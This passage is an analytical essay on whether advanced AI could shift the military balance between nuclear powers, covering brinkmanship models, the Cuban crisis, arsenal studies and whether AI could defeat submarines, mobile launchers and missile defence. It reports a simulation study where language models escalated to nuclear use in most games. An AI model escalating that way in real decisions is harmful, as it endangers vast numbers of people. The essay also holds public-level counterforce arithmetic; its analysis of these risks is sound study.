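Whether AI makes forces easier to find is also unsettled. Burdette and his co-authors at RAND expect AI to help the side that hides, by directing decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements timed to avoid satellites. ScienceBlog explains that combining many sensor reports into one picture is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. This limit matters less than it sounds, because an army needs only a good guess. A better argument for the hiding side is that no AI can analyse information its sensors never collected. The same contest applies to hiding submarines and missile launchers, where the stakes are far higher.

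Attackers in cyberspace now have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. RAND's study suggests that AI could reverse this by writing software with far fewer flaws. To benefit, governments and companies would have to replace a vast amount of old code, and an AI that guards a network can itself be attacked. A country that is months ahead could do much damage before its rivals finish replacing their code.

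AI could make Taiwan harder to invade but easier to blockade, so its effect on attack and defence there depends on what the United States and China are each trying to do. An invasion fleet would have to cross open water in large, visible ships, and thousands of AI-guided drones would make the crossing much more dangerous. In a blockade, similar drones would threaten any ship that tried to bring Taiwan fuel.

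## Chess, chicken and contests between nuclear powers

The third premise of the shift claim is that the stronger side wins contests between nuclear powers, even though the loser of a conventional war would still have its nuclear weapons.

People who accept this premise often have something like chess in mind. Computers have beaten the best human players since 1997, so if rivalry between great powers resembles chess, the country with the better AI should usually win.

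### What chess leaves out

In chess, both players see every piece on the board and know which moves the other can make. One player's gain is the other's loss, and no outcome is worse for both players than losing. Under these conditions, the result depends almost entirely on skill. The Elo rating system predicts that a player who is d points ahead will score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game on average, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives a score of 0.91. The best chess programs are roughly 800 points ahead of the best people, which gives 0.99.

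Leaders in a nuclear crisis know much less about their situation than chess players do. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded their removal. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) recounts how little each government knew about the other. The Soviet leadership decided on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war, but the Americans did not know this and were still preparing air strikes five days later. Soviet troops in Cuba had seen American spy planes overhead but had not told Moscow, so Soviet leaders were surprised that Washington had found the missiles.

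Better intelligence could correct some of this, but both countries could still lose almost everything at once, which cannot happen in chess.

### The game of chicken

In chicken, two drivers, A and B, speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both crash. The table shows invented payoffs, with A's first and B's second.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
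| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Chicken has two simple equilibria: A drives straight and B swerves, or B drives straight and A swerves. The table does not show which one will happen.

In another equilibrium, both players choose at random and drive straight 10 per cent of the time. Swerving and driving straight are then both worth −0.1 on average (0.1 × −1 for swerving, and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 for driving straight), and the players crash in 1 per cent of games. Oddly, if winning becomes worth 2 to A instead of 1, B drives straight more often, 18 per cent of the time, because B's behaviour has to keep A indifferent between the two choices. Few people would expect real leaders to behave like that, so the random equilibrium is a poor guide to who wins.

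Being the better driver does not help in any of the three equilibria.

Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to the game of chicken in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959). Brinkmanship is the practice of deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to make the other side yield. Russell described chicken as a sport of reckless young people and objected that statesmen were playing it with hundreds of millions of lives besides their own. He argued that governments might get away with brinkmanship a few times, but sooner or later neither side would be willing to swerve. If each crisis carried a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, 50 crises would together carry a risk of about 40 per cent.

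One weakness of the simple game of chicken as a model of nuclear crises is that players can only threaten to choose disaster outright. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is threatening national suicide, and the other side has good reason not to believe the threat.

### Schelling's altered chess

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, showed how such a threat could still work. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he added a fourth outcome to chess, disaster, which is worse for each player than losing.

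In his first version, disaster happens automatically if one player's queen and the other's knight are both across the centre line. Once White has moved a knight across, Black will keep the queen back, because crossing would mean certain disaster for both. The rule works like any other rule about where a piece may go, so good players plan around it, disaster never happens, and the better player still tends to win.

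In the second version, the referee rolls a die when the two pieces are across the line. If it comes up one, both players suffer the disaster. Otherwise the game goes on, and the referee rolls again if both pieces are still across after the next move.

Now Black might move the queen across even though White's knight is already there. The move carries a one-in-six chance of disaster, which Black may be willing to accept. White then has to withdraw the knight or share the risk of another roll. Players can intimidate each other this way, and a player who is losing on the board can do it as well as one who is winning.

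The pieces also change in value. Chess players usually count a queen as worth three knights, but here a knight creates as much risk as a queen, because the referee rolls the same die whichever of them crossed the line last. A country with a few dozen warheads and a weak army is like the player with the knight.

The risk of disaster rises from 17 per cent with one roll to 31 per cent with two and 42 per cent with three (1 − (5/6)³).

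The die stands for everything in a crisis that leaders do not fully control. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), list examples from the Cuban crisis: a confused American pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another American plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and warning systems falsely reported missile attacks. Schelling called a threat that relies on such risks a "threat that leaves something to chance".

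Dixit and colleagues explain why a leader would want such a threat. Any threat might fail, or the leader might carry it out by accident, so it is sensible to use the smallest one that works. If the only threat available is nuclear war, a leader can make it smaller by threatening a risk of war instead of certain war. To create that risk, the leader must give up the ability to fully prevent the war later, which they describe as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control".

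### How much risk a player will accept

A player in Schelling's second game has to decide whether to stay in for one more roll or give way. Call the chance of disaster p, and suppose that the opponent will yield if the players survive the roll. Staying in is then worth (1 − p) × win + p × disaster on average, and giving way is worth concede. The player should stay in as long as

p ≤ (win − concede) / (win − disaster).

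A player who values winning at 1, conceding at −1 and disaster at −10 will accept a risk of disaster of up to 2/11, or 18 per cent, rather than concede. One roll of the die carries a risk of just under 17 per cent, so this player rolls. An opponent who cares half as much about the dispute values winning at 0.5 and conceding at −0.5, with disaster still at −10. This opponent's limit is 1/10.5, which is under 10 per cent, so the opponent concedes.

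Skill does not appear in the formula. The player who cares more wins, even with a worse position on the board.

A player deciding whether to roll again also ignores the risk already survived. Someone who would have refused a 42 per cent risk at the start might accept three rolls in a row, because they consider only the next roll each time and victory seems close.

The formula assumes that the player is sure the opponent will yield, but a player's beliefs about the opponent can matter as much as the stakes. If the opponent may hold out after the roll, and the player would then give up, staying in is worthwhile with the first set of values only if the player is at least 90 per cent sure that the opponent will yield. At exactly 90 per cent, staying in is worth (5/6) × (0.9 − 0.1) − (1/6) × 10 = −1, the same as conceding.

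A value of −10 may also understate how bad nuclear war would be, which makes staying in look better. If war is 1,000 times as bad as winning is good, the highest risk worth accepting falls to 0.2 per cent. Yet President Kennedy told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been between one in three and even. Either he thought conceding would be extremely bad, or he did not weigh the risk this way during the crisis.

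### What AI could change

If this model is right, AI affects a contest between nuclear powers only by changing the stakes, the damage they expect or what each believes about the other. The table shows how far some hypothetical changes would move the limit.

| Case | Win | Concede | Disaster | Greatest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | −1 | −10 | 18% |
| Disaster slightly less bad | 1 | −1 | −9 | 20% |
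| Disaster half as bad | 1 | −1 | −5 | 33% |
| Conceding almost as bad as disaster | 1 | −9 | −10 | 91% |
| A small slice of the dispute | 0.1 | −0.1 | −10 | 2% |

Reducing the damage helps a player a lot only if the reduction is large. AI could achieve that by making a disarming strike or missile defence work, which would change the game. An improvement that saved only a tenth of the cities at risk would barely move the limit.

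Higher stakes could work against the country that leads in AI. If Chinese leaders came to believe that one more concession would leave China permanently under American control, they would see conceding as almost as bad as war and would accept up to a 91 per cent risk of war rather than concede. An American lead could therefore make China more dangerous to threaten, and the same would be true of the United States if China led.

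The most direct use of skill is to form better beliefs. An AI with access to a rival's messages and information about its leaders' habits might raise a government's confidence from 80 to 95 per cent that the rival would yield. In the example above, that increase makes holding out a better choice than giving way. The same ability helps in poker, where AI systems already beat the best professionals.

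The Cuban missile crisis shows both the value of such knowledge and its limits. By 25 October the Soviet leaders were willing to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, though they meant to look for a better deal first. If Kennedy had known this, he could have bargained harder. But the knowledge would not have removed the role of chance, and he might have thought an invasion safer than it was. American planes found short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba only late in the crisis, and the Soviet leadership had twice drafted orders allowing its commander there to use them against an invasion, then cancelled both before sending them.

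Some of what a government needs to know may not exist yet, because leaders often do not decide how much risk they will run until they have to. Kennedy's advisers changed their minds within days. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, went from favouring no action to favouring a surprise air attack.

AI could matter most in disputes too small to justify any serious risk. In the last row of the table, the victim would accept only a 2 per cent risk to recover what it had lost. If a state's forces could seize a minor island in hours, its rival would have to accept the loss or start a dangerous fight over very little. Ten such gains could add up to something the rival would never have conceded at once. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had hoped for something similar in Cuba, where he planned to reveal the missiles only after they were ready. He failed partly because Kennedy expected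 the Soviet Union to use the missiles next to force the Western powers out of West Berlin. Dixit and colleagues find that Kennedy was largely right.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon applies Schelling's reasoning to AI in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues. He argues that nuclear weapons turn conflicts between major powers from "wrestling matches", decided by size, strength and skill, into "auctions", in which states bid by running a higher risk of escalation or accepting limited nuclear damage. The side that is losing on the battlefield can always raise the bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome becomes at least as important as the balance of conventional forces.

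In an ordinary auction only the winner pays, but in this one both sides bear the risk for as long as the bidding lasts. Schelling compared the rivals to two climbers chained together near the edge of a cliff. The stronger climber cannot push the weaker one off without going over too, but either can frighten the other by stepping closer to the edge.

Fearon uses the example of North Korea, where Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than the United States, China or South Korea cares about removing him. In the formula, losing power is almost as bad for Kim as nuclear war, so his limit might be 91 per cent. Even if the United States expected a war with North Korea to do only half the damage of a war with a larger nuclear power, its limit in a moderately important dispute would be about 18 per cent (1/5.5), and that gap is too large for better AI to close.

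North Korea is an ambiguous case for Fearon's argument. Nobody invaded it in the 53 years between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. It has a treaty with China and enough artillery to do terrible damage to Seoul, which Fearon acknowledges is dangerously vulnerable even to conventional attack. The United States might not invade today even if North Korea had no nuclear weapons. The comparison with Iraq and Libya supports Fearon better. Neither had nuclear weapons or a great-power ally, and the United States helped overthrow both governments by force.

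The auction also limits what a weak nuclear state can take. Nuclear weapons help a state most in keeping what it already has. Kim's bombs protect him, but they don't win him South Korea, because South Koreans care at least as much about their independence as he does about ruling them.

Schelling reasoned similarly about the conventional superpowers of his day. *Arms and Influence* discusses the Hungarian uprising of 1956, which Soviet troops crushed. According to the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Western governments stayed out because the Soviet Union was strong enough and likely enough to fight that Hungary was not worth the risk, not because they thought the Soviets were stronger or would suffer less in a war.

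It is harder to judge who cares more about Taiwan. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, notes that nobody doubted Churchill when he said the British would fight on their beaches, since people expect a country to defend its homeland. Going to war over Poland was a policy, which a government can change. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. The people of Taiwan have the most at stake but no nuclear weapons, so the United States would have to take risks on their behalf, and China might doubt how much risk it would accept.

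Conventional strength still affects which side must decide whether to escalate. The US Navy controlled the sea around Cuba, so when Kennedy announced a blockade, the Soviet Union had to turn its ships round or risk a clash. If AI let one side control the waters around Taiwan, the other would have to back down or take the frightening step of breaking that control. This is probably the best reply to the claim that skill does not matter. Skill can force an opponent to choose between yielding and risking escalation, though it does not guarantee that the opponent will yield.

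### Whether a larger nuclear arsenal helps

Political scientists have tested whether nuclear strength wins disputes, and they disagree. Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. These crises involved 26 pairs of opponents, and he counted each pair once from each side, for 52 observations. The state with more nuclear weapons achieved its basic goals in 14 of 26 cases (54 per cent), compared with 4 of 26 (15 per cent) for the state with fewer.

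Kroenig's explanation fits the formula. A state with more weapons can destroy more of its rival's weapons before they are used, so it expects less damage from a war and will run a greater risk of one.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They examined more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force if it refused. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time, and threats by other states about a third. After allowing for differences between the cases, they found no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats more effective. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking territory, and that using one to enforce a minor demand would do the threatening state too much harm for the threat to be believable.

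The studies measure different things. Kroenig examines how crises between nuclear powers ended, including crises in which one side only wanted to keep what it had. Sechser and Fuhrmann examine demands for change, and most of the targets had no nuclear weapons. A larger arsenal could help a state stand firm in a crisis without helping it extract concessions.

Kroenig's result is also less secure than 52 observations suggest. If no pair had two winners, 18 pairs produced a winner. By chance alone, the better-armed side would win 14 or more of those 18 only about 1.5 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But several pairs come from the same crisis. The United States, which often had the larger arsenal, also had the stronger navy, more allies and more money, any of which might explain its record. Some of the crises were barely nuclear contests, such as a 1984 dispute over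 fighter aircraft that Washington wrongly thought the Soviet Union was sending to Nicaragua.

The Cuban crisis supports both sides. The United States had far more missiles that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union had at home that could reach the United States. American reconnaissance had found only four of those Soviet missiles operational. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, as Kroenig would expect. Yet Kennedy turned from an air strike to a blockade partly because the CIA judged that some of the missiles in Cuba were already working, so a small arsenal restrained a country with a much larger one. Khrushchev also got a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a secret one that it would remove its missiles from Turkey.

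Khrushchev's demands depended more on how determined he thought the Americans were than on the number of missiles. On the morning of 26 October he offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba in return for a promise not to invade. He then also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, although the balance of nuclear forces had not changed overnight. Dixit and colleagues attribute the new demand to the Navy's gentle enforcement of the blockade and to conciliatory articles in American newspapers, one of which had suggested that trade.

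Even Kroenig's finding gives limited support to the claim that AI changes the balance of global power. He argues that a larger nuclear arsenal helps because it reduces the damage the other side can do. Faster planning or better drones would bring the same advantage only if they also reduced that damage.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had AI models play both sides of invented nuclear crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by their makers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

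On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced its intended move and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The program revealed both actions at once and gave territory to the side that had escalated further. Any nuclear-level action also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that escalated it by one to three more steps, a mechanism similar to Schelling's die.

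News reports of the study often said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Payne gives that figure, 20 games out of 21, both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and for games with "tactical nuclear use", meaning strikes on military targets. He counts any action at step 450 or higher, on a scale that ends at 1,000, as tactical nuclear use. But steps 850 and 950 are threats to attack cities, which a model could choose without firing anything, and Payne mentions three cases of strategic threats made without nuclear use. The share of games in which a model used a nuclear weapon may therefore be somewhat below 95 per cent, though it was clearly high.

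All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lower level of escalation, which an accident then raised to all-out war.

The models most willing to escalate usually won. In games with no deadline, Claude won all six of its matches against other models, while GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches, even though Payne reports that it had 57 per cent of the nuclear power. Its opponents came to predict its restraint. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated far more and won six of its eight matches, while Claude won only two of six. Conceding is more damaging under a deadline because there is less chance to recover lost ground later, and the formula predicts that players will then accept more risk.

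The game's rules produced some of the results that appear to strongly support Schelling. The side that escalated further gained territory, which gave the models a reason to escalate. Payne finds it alarming that no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, but under these rules conceding could only lose ground. Some instructions also pushed the models hard toward escalation. In one scenario, both models' instructions stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. The game also could not imitate real leaders' fear for their own lives and families.

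Nuclear threats mostly failed to make opponents back down. After 268 nuclear-level actions, the opponent reduced its level only 25 per cent of the time. For actions at step 450 or above, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. The 14 per cent figure comes from only 28 cases.

Payne acknowledges the small number of games and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The study is weak evidence about how human leaders would behave, but better evidence that a model's risk-taking can change abruptly depending on how someone describes its situation. GPT-5.2's typical highest step rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one.

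### Throwing away the steering wheel

The strategist Herman Kahn suggested in the 1960s that a driver could win at chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The driver can then no longer swerve, so the opponent must choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, and should swerve. *Credible Commitments*, a text on strategic threats, lists three ways to make a threat believable: reducing one's own freedom of action (as this driver does), changing the future payoffs, and manipulating risk.

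A government could try this by giving an AI system control of its response to an attack. Once deterrence had failed, a human leader might lose the will to retaliate because it would save nobody, but a machine would do as its programmers intended. According to Payne, experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more believable because people have less control over them.

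Kahn saw that throwing away the steering wheel fails if the opponent is not watching and is fatal if both drivers do it. AI makes the first problem worse, because an opponent can see a discarded steering wheel but not whether a computer has a hidden override. Every government would want an override in case of a false alarm, and every rival would suspect that one existed. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. The Soviets kept a human crew in the system and kept its existence secret, so it could not intimidate the Americans.

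The risk also lasts longer than the crisis. Suppose an automated system has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of launching by mistake. Over a 13-day crisis like the one in 1962, the chance of a mistaken launch is about 1.3 per cent, which a determined government might accept. If the government leaves the system running for ten years, the chance rises to about 97 per cent.

In theory, an AI could let a government choose the size of the risk. Its programmers could tell it to escalate with a probability of one in 50 each day, a smaller and more believable threat than certain war. But they would have to know that it would behave as intended in unfamiliar situations. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A government that tested such a system only in calm conditions would badly misjudge the risk it was creating.

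Governments may not need an automated system to make nuclear threats frightening. The political scientist Robert Powell argued that if leaders stay in control of escalation and behave rationally, nothing is left to chance and brinkmanship cannot work. Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders are themselves a source of chance, because they may overreact to an accident, lose their temper after a humiliation or misread what the other side's forces are doing. Since neither leader can be sure how the other will react, a nuclear threat can be frightening even though carrying it out would be irrational. Human leaders therefore already do some of what an automated system would do, and they can still call off an attack after a false alarm.

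The American and Chinese governments have publicly rejected full automation. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country can check whether the other complies.

Automating conventional weapons is more likely and could create a similar commitment on a smaller scale. China could surround Taiwan with drones that attack any ship crossing a certain line, or the United States could use drones against an invasion fleet. Either country could show the other that its drones were in place and would act without waiting for orders. The opponent would then have to decide whether to take the next dangerous step. If both countries did this in the same waters, their drones could start a battle before either government had decided to fight, and the governments would have to stop it from becoming a nuclear war.

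## Whether AI could end nuclear deterrence

The weaker side in a nuclear crisis can hold out only if it can retaliate. If AI let one state destroy its rival's nuclear weapons or stop them all in flight, a crisis between them would no longer be a game of chicken, because only the rival would suffer in a nuclear war. Strength would then decide the outcome, as it did before nuclear weapons.

That could give the state the decisive strategic advantage that Davidson looked for in economic growth alone. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the term, which requires advantages large enough for "complete world domination".

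### The argument for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest case that AI could end nuclear deterrence in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagines a country with a billion automated scientists, all smarter than the best human ones, who fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. He thinks the US-led coalition had a lead of about 20 or 30 years in the 1991 Gulf War, when it destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31.

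Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to extend to nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers. Mouse-sized drones would slip into the enemy's country and sabotage its missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough after a very rapid jump to superintelligence.

The Gulf War is a poor guide to whether AI could end nuclear deterrence. As Biddle showed, American technology did so well partly because the Iraqis made bad mistakes. The standard of success was also much lower than it would be against a nuclear power, since a country can celebrate a victory in which it lost 31 tanks but not one in which it lost 31 cities.

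*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure but leaves its missiles intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance. Its examples of capabilities that could create a monopoly include detecting submarines wherever they hide, pinpointing every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that stops any retaliation. The paper says only that AI might make these possible and does not work out how.

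Both arguments depend on how far ahead the leader is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country with very advanced AI might dominate one with today's AI but not one that is only slightly behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by roughly seven months, a gap that would be decisive only if progress became extremely fast.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening for low-frequency sound, which travels far but gets distorted on the way. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that submarines are getting quieter while commercial shipping makes the oceans noisier. Missile submarines are already so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

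AI could help find submarines by combining many weak clues, such as a faint hum on a microphone, a magnetic signal that may come from a steel hull, and a slight wake in a satellite radar image. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten submarines are hidden in 50 million square kilometres of ocean, divided into 500,000 squares. Any one square has a 1 in 50,000 chance of holding a submarine. If each clue is ten times as likely when a submarine is there, and the clues are independent, three of them in the same square raise the chance to about 1 in 50, and a fourth raises it to about 1 in 6. That is a large improvement, but the navy would still have about five false leads for each submarine.

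*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Govind Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a leader in AI might do better. It proposes large fleets of satellites that carry radar to spot wakes and lasers to detect submarines as deep as 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The technology mostly exists in some form, and Pimpale thinks the main obstacle is cost. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork.

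Physical limits constrain the lasers before cost does. In the clearest ocean water, blue light loses roughly 2 per cent of its strength per metre, so about 0.03 per cent survives the trip down to 200 metres and back. In murkier water that absorbs 10 per cent per metre, effectively nothing comes back. Clouds also block the beam.

Cost matters more for the drones. If a drone can hear a submarine 5 kilometres away, it covers about 80 square kilometres, so watching 50 million square kilometres would take more than 600,000 drones. At $1 million each, they would cost over $600 billion. A tenfold fall in price would cut that to about $60 billion, which the United States could afford. Pimpale has a point here, though someone would also have to recharge, repair and communicate with the drones.

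Defenders would respond with measures to keep their submarines from being found. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers or send out drones that imitate one. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where they can destroy an enemy's sensors. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, relays a more unusual suggestion that countries put missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no foreign navy can follow.

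History gives some support to each side. During parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond. Such vulnerability can therefore last for years, although the United States could never find everything.

### Finding mobile launchers

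Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels and under bridges and netting, and move from one hiding place to another. AI looks well suited to finding these trucks, because satellites already collect more pictures than analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can take photographs for training a model to recognize them.

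A launcher that has moved since the last picture could be anywhere within driving distance. At 60 kilometres an hour, it can travel 30 kilometres during an attacking missile's half-hour flight. If a warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, covering a circle with a 30-kilometre radius takes about 100 warheads. A missile fired from a nearby submarine on a low path could arrive in about ten minutes, by Pimpale's estimate, and 11 warheads would then be enough. Roads and terrain would narrow the search further. Continuous tracking, with updates to the missile in flight, could cut the number to one or two.

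Low-tech countermeasures can work because of the same geometry. If a launcher drives twice as fast, the attacker has to cover four times the area. Decoys also help. If AI could tell 200 real launchers from 800 fakes with 99 per cent accuracy, it would still dismiss two real launchers as fakes, on average. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down or blind the satellites, though that might start the war it was trying to deter.

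### Disabling command systems

An attacker could block the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. Lalwani says the American system for detecting an attack and passing on orders has more than 150 parts, and the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, puts the number at more than 250. Some are satellites, radars and computer networks that a very good hacker might disrupt. Others are bunkers as deep as 700 metres, which are easy to find but may survive even a direct nuclear hit.

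Fearon's answer to hacking is to isolate the most important computers from outside networks and to use codes printed on paper. Isolation isn't a complete defence. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. But an attacker who gets in usually gains only time, because the missiles still exist and their owner will try to restore contact with them. The attacker has to destroy the missiles before the owner succeeds.

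Retaliation may not need an order from the capital. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Such arrangements reduce what an enemy would gain by attacking the command system, but they make accidental war more likely.

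### Near-perfect missile defence

Missile defence has always been expensive compared with the missiles it has to stop. Long-range warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive in less than 30 minutes. They can also come with light decoys that look the same to radar while they are in space. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

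Aschenbrenner points to April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99 per cent of some 300 Iranian drones and missiles. Most were slow drones and cruise missiles, or ballistic missiles with a much shorter range than those needed to cross the Pacific. Israel is also small, so its interceptors had far less ground to protect.

Pimpale's argument about costs is harder to dismiss. The defence cannot keep up if an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, but it can if an interceptor costs $100,000. That would take a hundredfold fall in price, though, and he forecasts a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Decoys raise the cost of defence further. If each missile releases one warhead and ten decoys, and the defence fires four interceptors at each object to be safe, it needs 44 interceptors per missile, which would cost $4.4 million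 even at $100,000 each.

AI might reduce that number by distinguishing warheads from decoys. But it would need reliable data on the decoys to learn how, and the country that makes them can hide or falsify that data in its missile tests.

A country can also deliver nuclear weapons by routes that a missile defence doesn't cover. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that carries a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Fearon adds that a state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities or hide them on the seabed, and he notes that drug smugglers get large cargoes past determined governments. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Hidden bombs would be a frightening deterrent, because a crew might lose one or set it off by mistake.

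### Destroying everything at once

An attacker has to succeed against nearly every weapon at about the same time. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs about a 99.97 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, or one failure in every 3,900 attempts.

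Extra warheads solve part of this problem. If four warheads each have a 90 per cent chance of destroying a target and fail independently, all four will fail only once in 10,000 times. But they will all miss a launcher that isn't where the attacker thinks it is.

Failures may also be linked across launchers. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a new kind of netting hides all 200 launchers from the attacker's AI and they all survive. The remaining failures are independent, and each launcher still has a 99 per cent chance of being hit overall. The chance of destroying every launcher then rises from 13 to 36 per cent, because more of the failures happen together. In the extreme case, where either all the launchers survive or none do, it is 99 per cent. Linked failures therefore make a perfect strike more likely, but they also make a failed strike much worse, since in the netting example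 the attacker has a 1 in 200 chance of facing the entire force.

Missile defence also makes the attacker's task much easier if it only has to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. Suppose each launcher carries one warhead, the strike destroys 99 per cent of the launchers, and the defence stops 95 per cent of the remaining missiles. Each launcher then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting a warhead through. If failures are independent, the chance that nothing gets through is about 90 per cent, so neither the strike nor the defence has to be close to perfect. Many sceptics consider the routes one at a time and can miss this combined effect.

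Fearon's main objection rests on the attacker's uncertainty about these percentages. A disarming strike combines thousands of uncertain steps, happens once and allows no realistic trial. An air traffic system is also very complex, but its operators can learn from millions of flights. If an AI calculates a 95 per cent chance of success, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it has misunderstood the enemy's defences and the strike will fail, the real chance of success is 76 per cent. The AI can't remove that doubt by simulating the attack again, because the simulation uses the same assumptions.

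An attacker could test part of its plan. A navy might follow enemy submarines for years and check its tracking each time one returned to port. This would be good evidence that it could find them in peacetime, but the navy would learn little about decoys and tactics the enemy was saving for a war.

### Whether computers can solve the problem

Edward Geist of RAND argues in his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, that some of the problems in a disarming strike are too hard for any computer. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, explains Geist's reasoning in a review of the book (Lin, 2025). One problem is false information. A report of a launcher in a forest may come from a broken sensor or an enemy agent, and a government needs some theory of which reports to ignore. It cannot get that theory from more reports of the same doubtful quality. Geist said in a 2023 interview carried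 by the Missouri public radio station KBIA that a bigger computer cannot make up for missing knowledge.

Geist's other argument is that in hard cases, the work of combining data grows faster than any realistic supply of computing power. If each of 20 objects on a map may be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a million possible combinations. With 300 objects, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Good software doesn't check them one by one, and more data rules many of them out, but more data also takes more work to combine.

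Lin recommends the book but sees two limits to this argument. The mathematical results concern the worst case, and the problems on real battlefields may be easier. A computer can also often find a nearly optimal answer much faster than the optimal one. The argument also assumes that such problems have no fast solution, which nobody has proved.

But approximate answers are less useful here than in ordinary war. Lin gives the example of a method guaranteed to get within a factor of two of the best possible result. An artillery commander could do very well with a plan that was sure to find at least half of the enemy's guns, but the same guarantee would be useless against nuclear launchers. Still, Geist's point about missing information is more convincing, because it would hold even if someone discovered a fast method.

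AI also helps a state hide its forces. The defender knows its own forces, can test decoys against its own sensors, and can use AI to design better decoys. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "fog of war machine", an AI that produces elaborate deceptions, among the weapons that might undermine deterrence. A state could also use one to protect its submarines.

### Routes nobody foresees

People who expect superintelligence respond to all this by saying that it may find a route nobody has thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read about the remark and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

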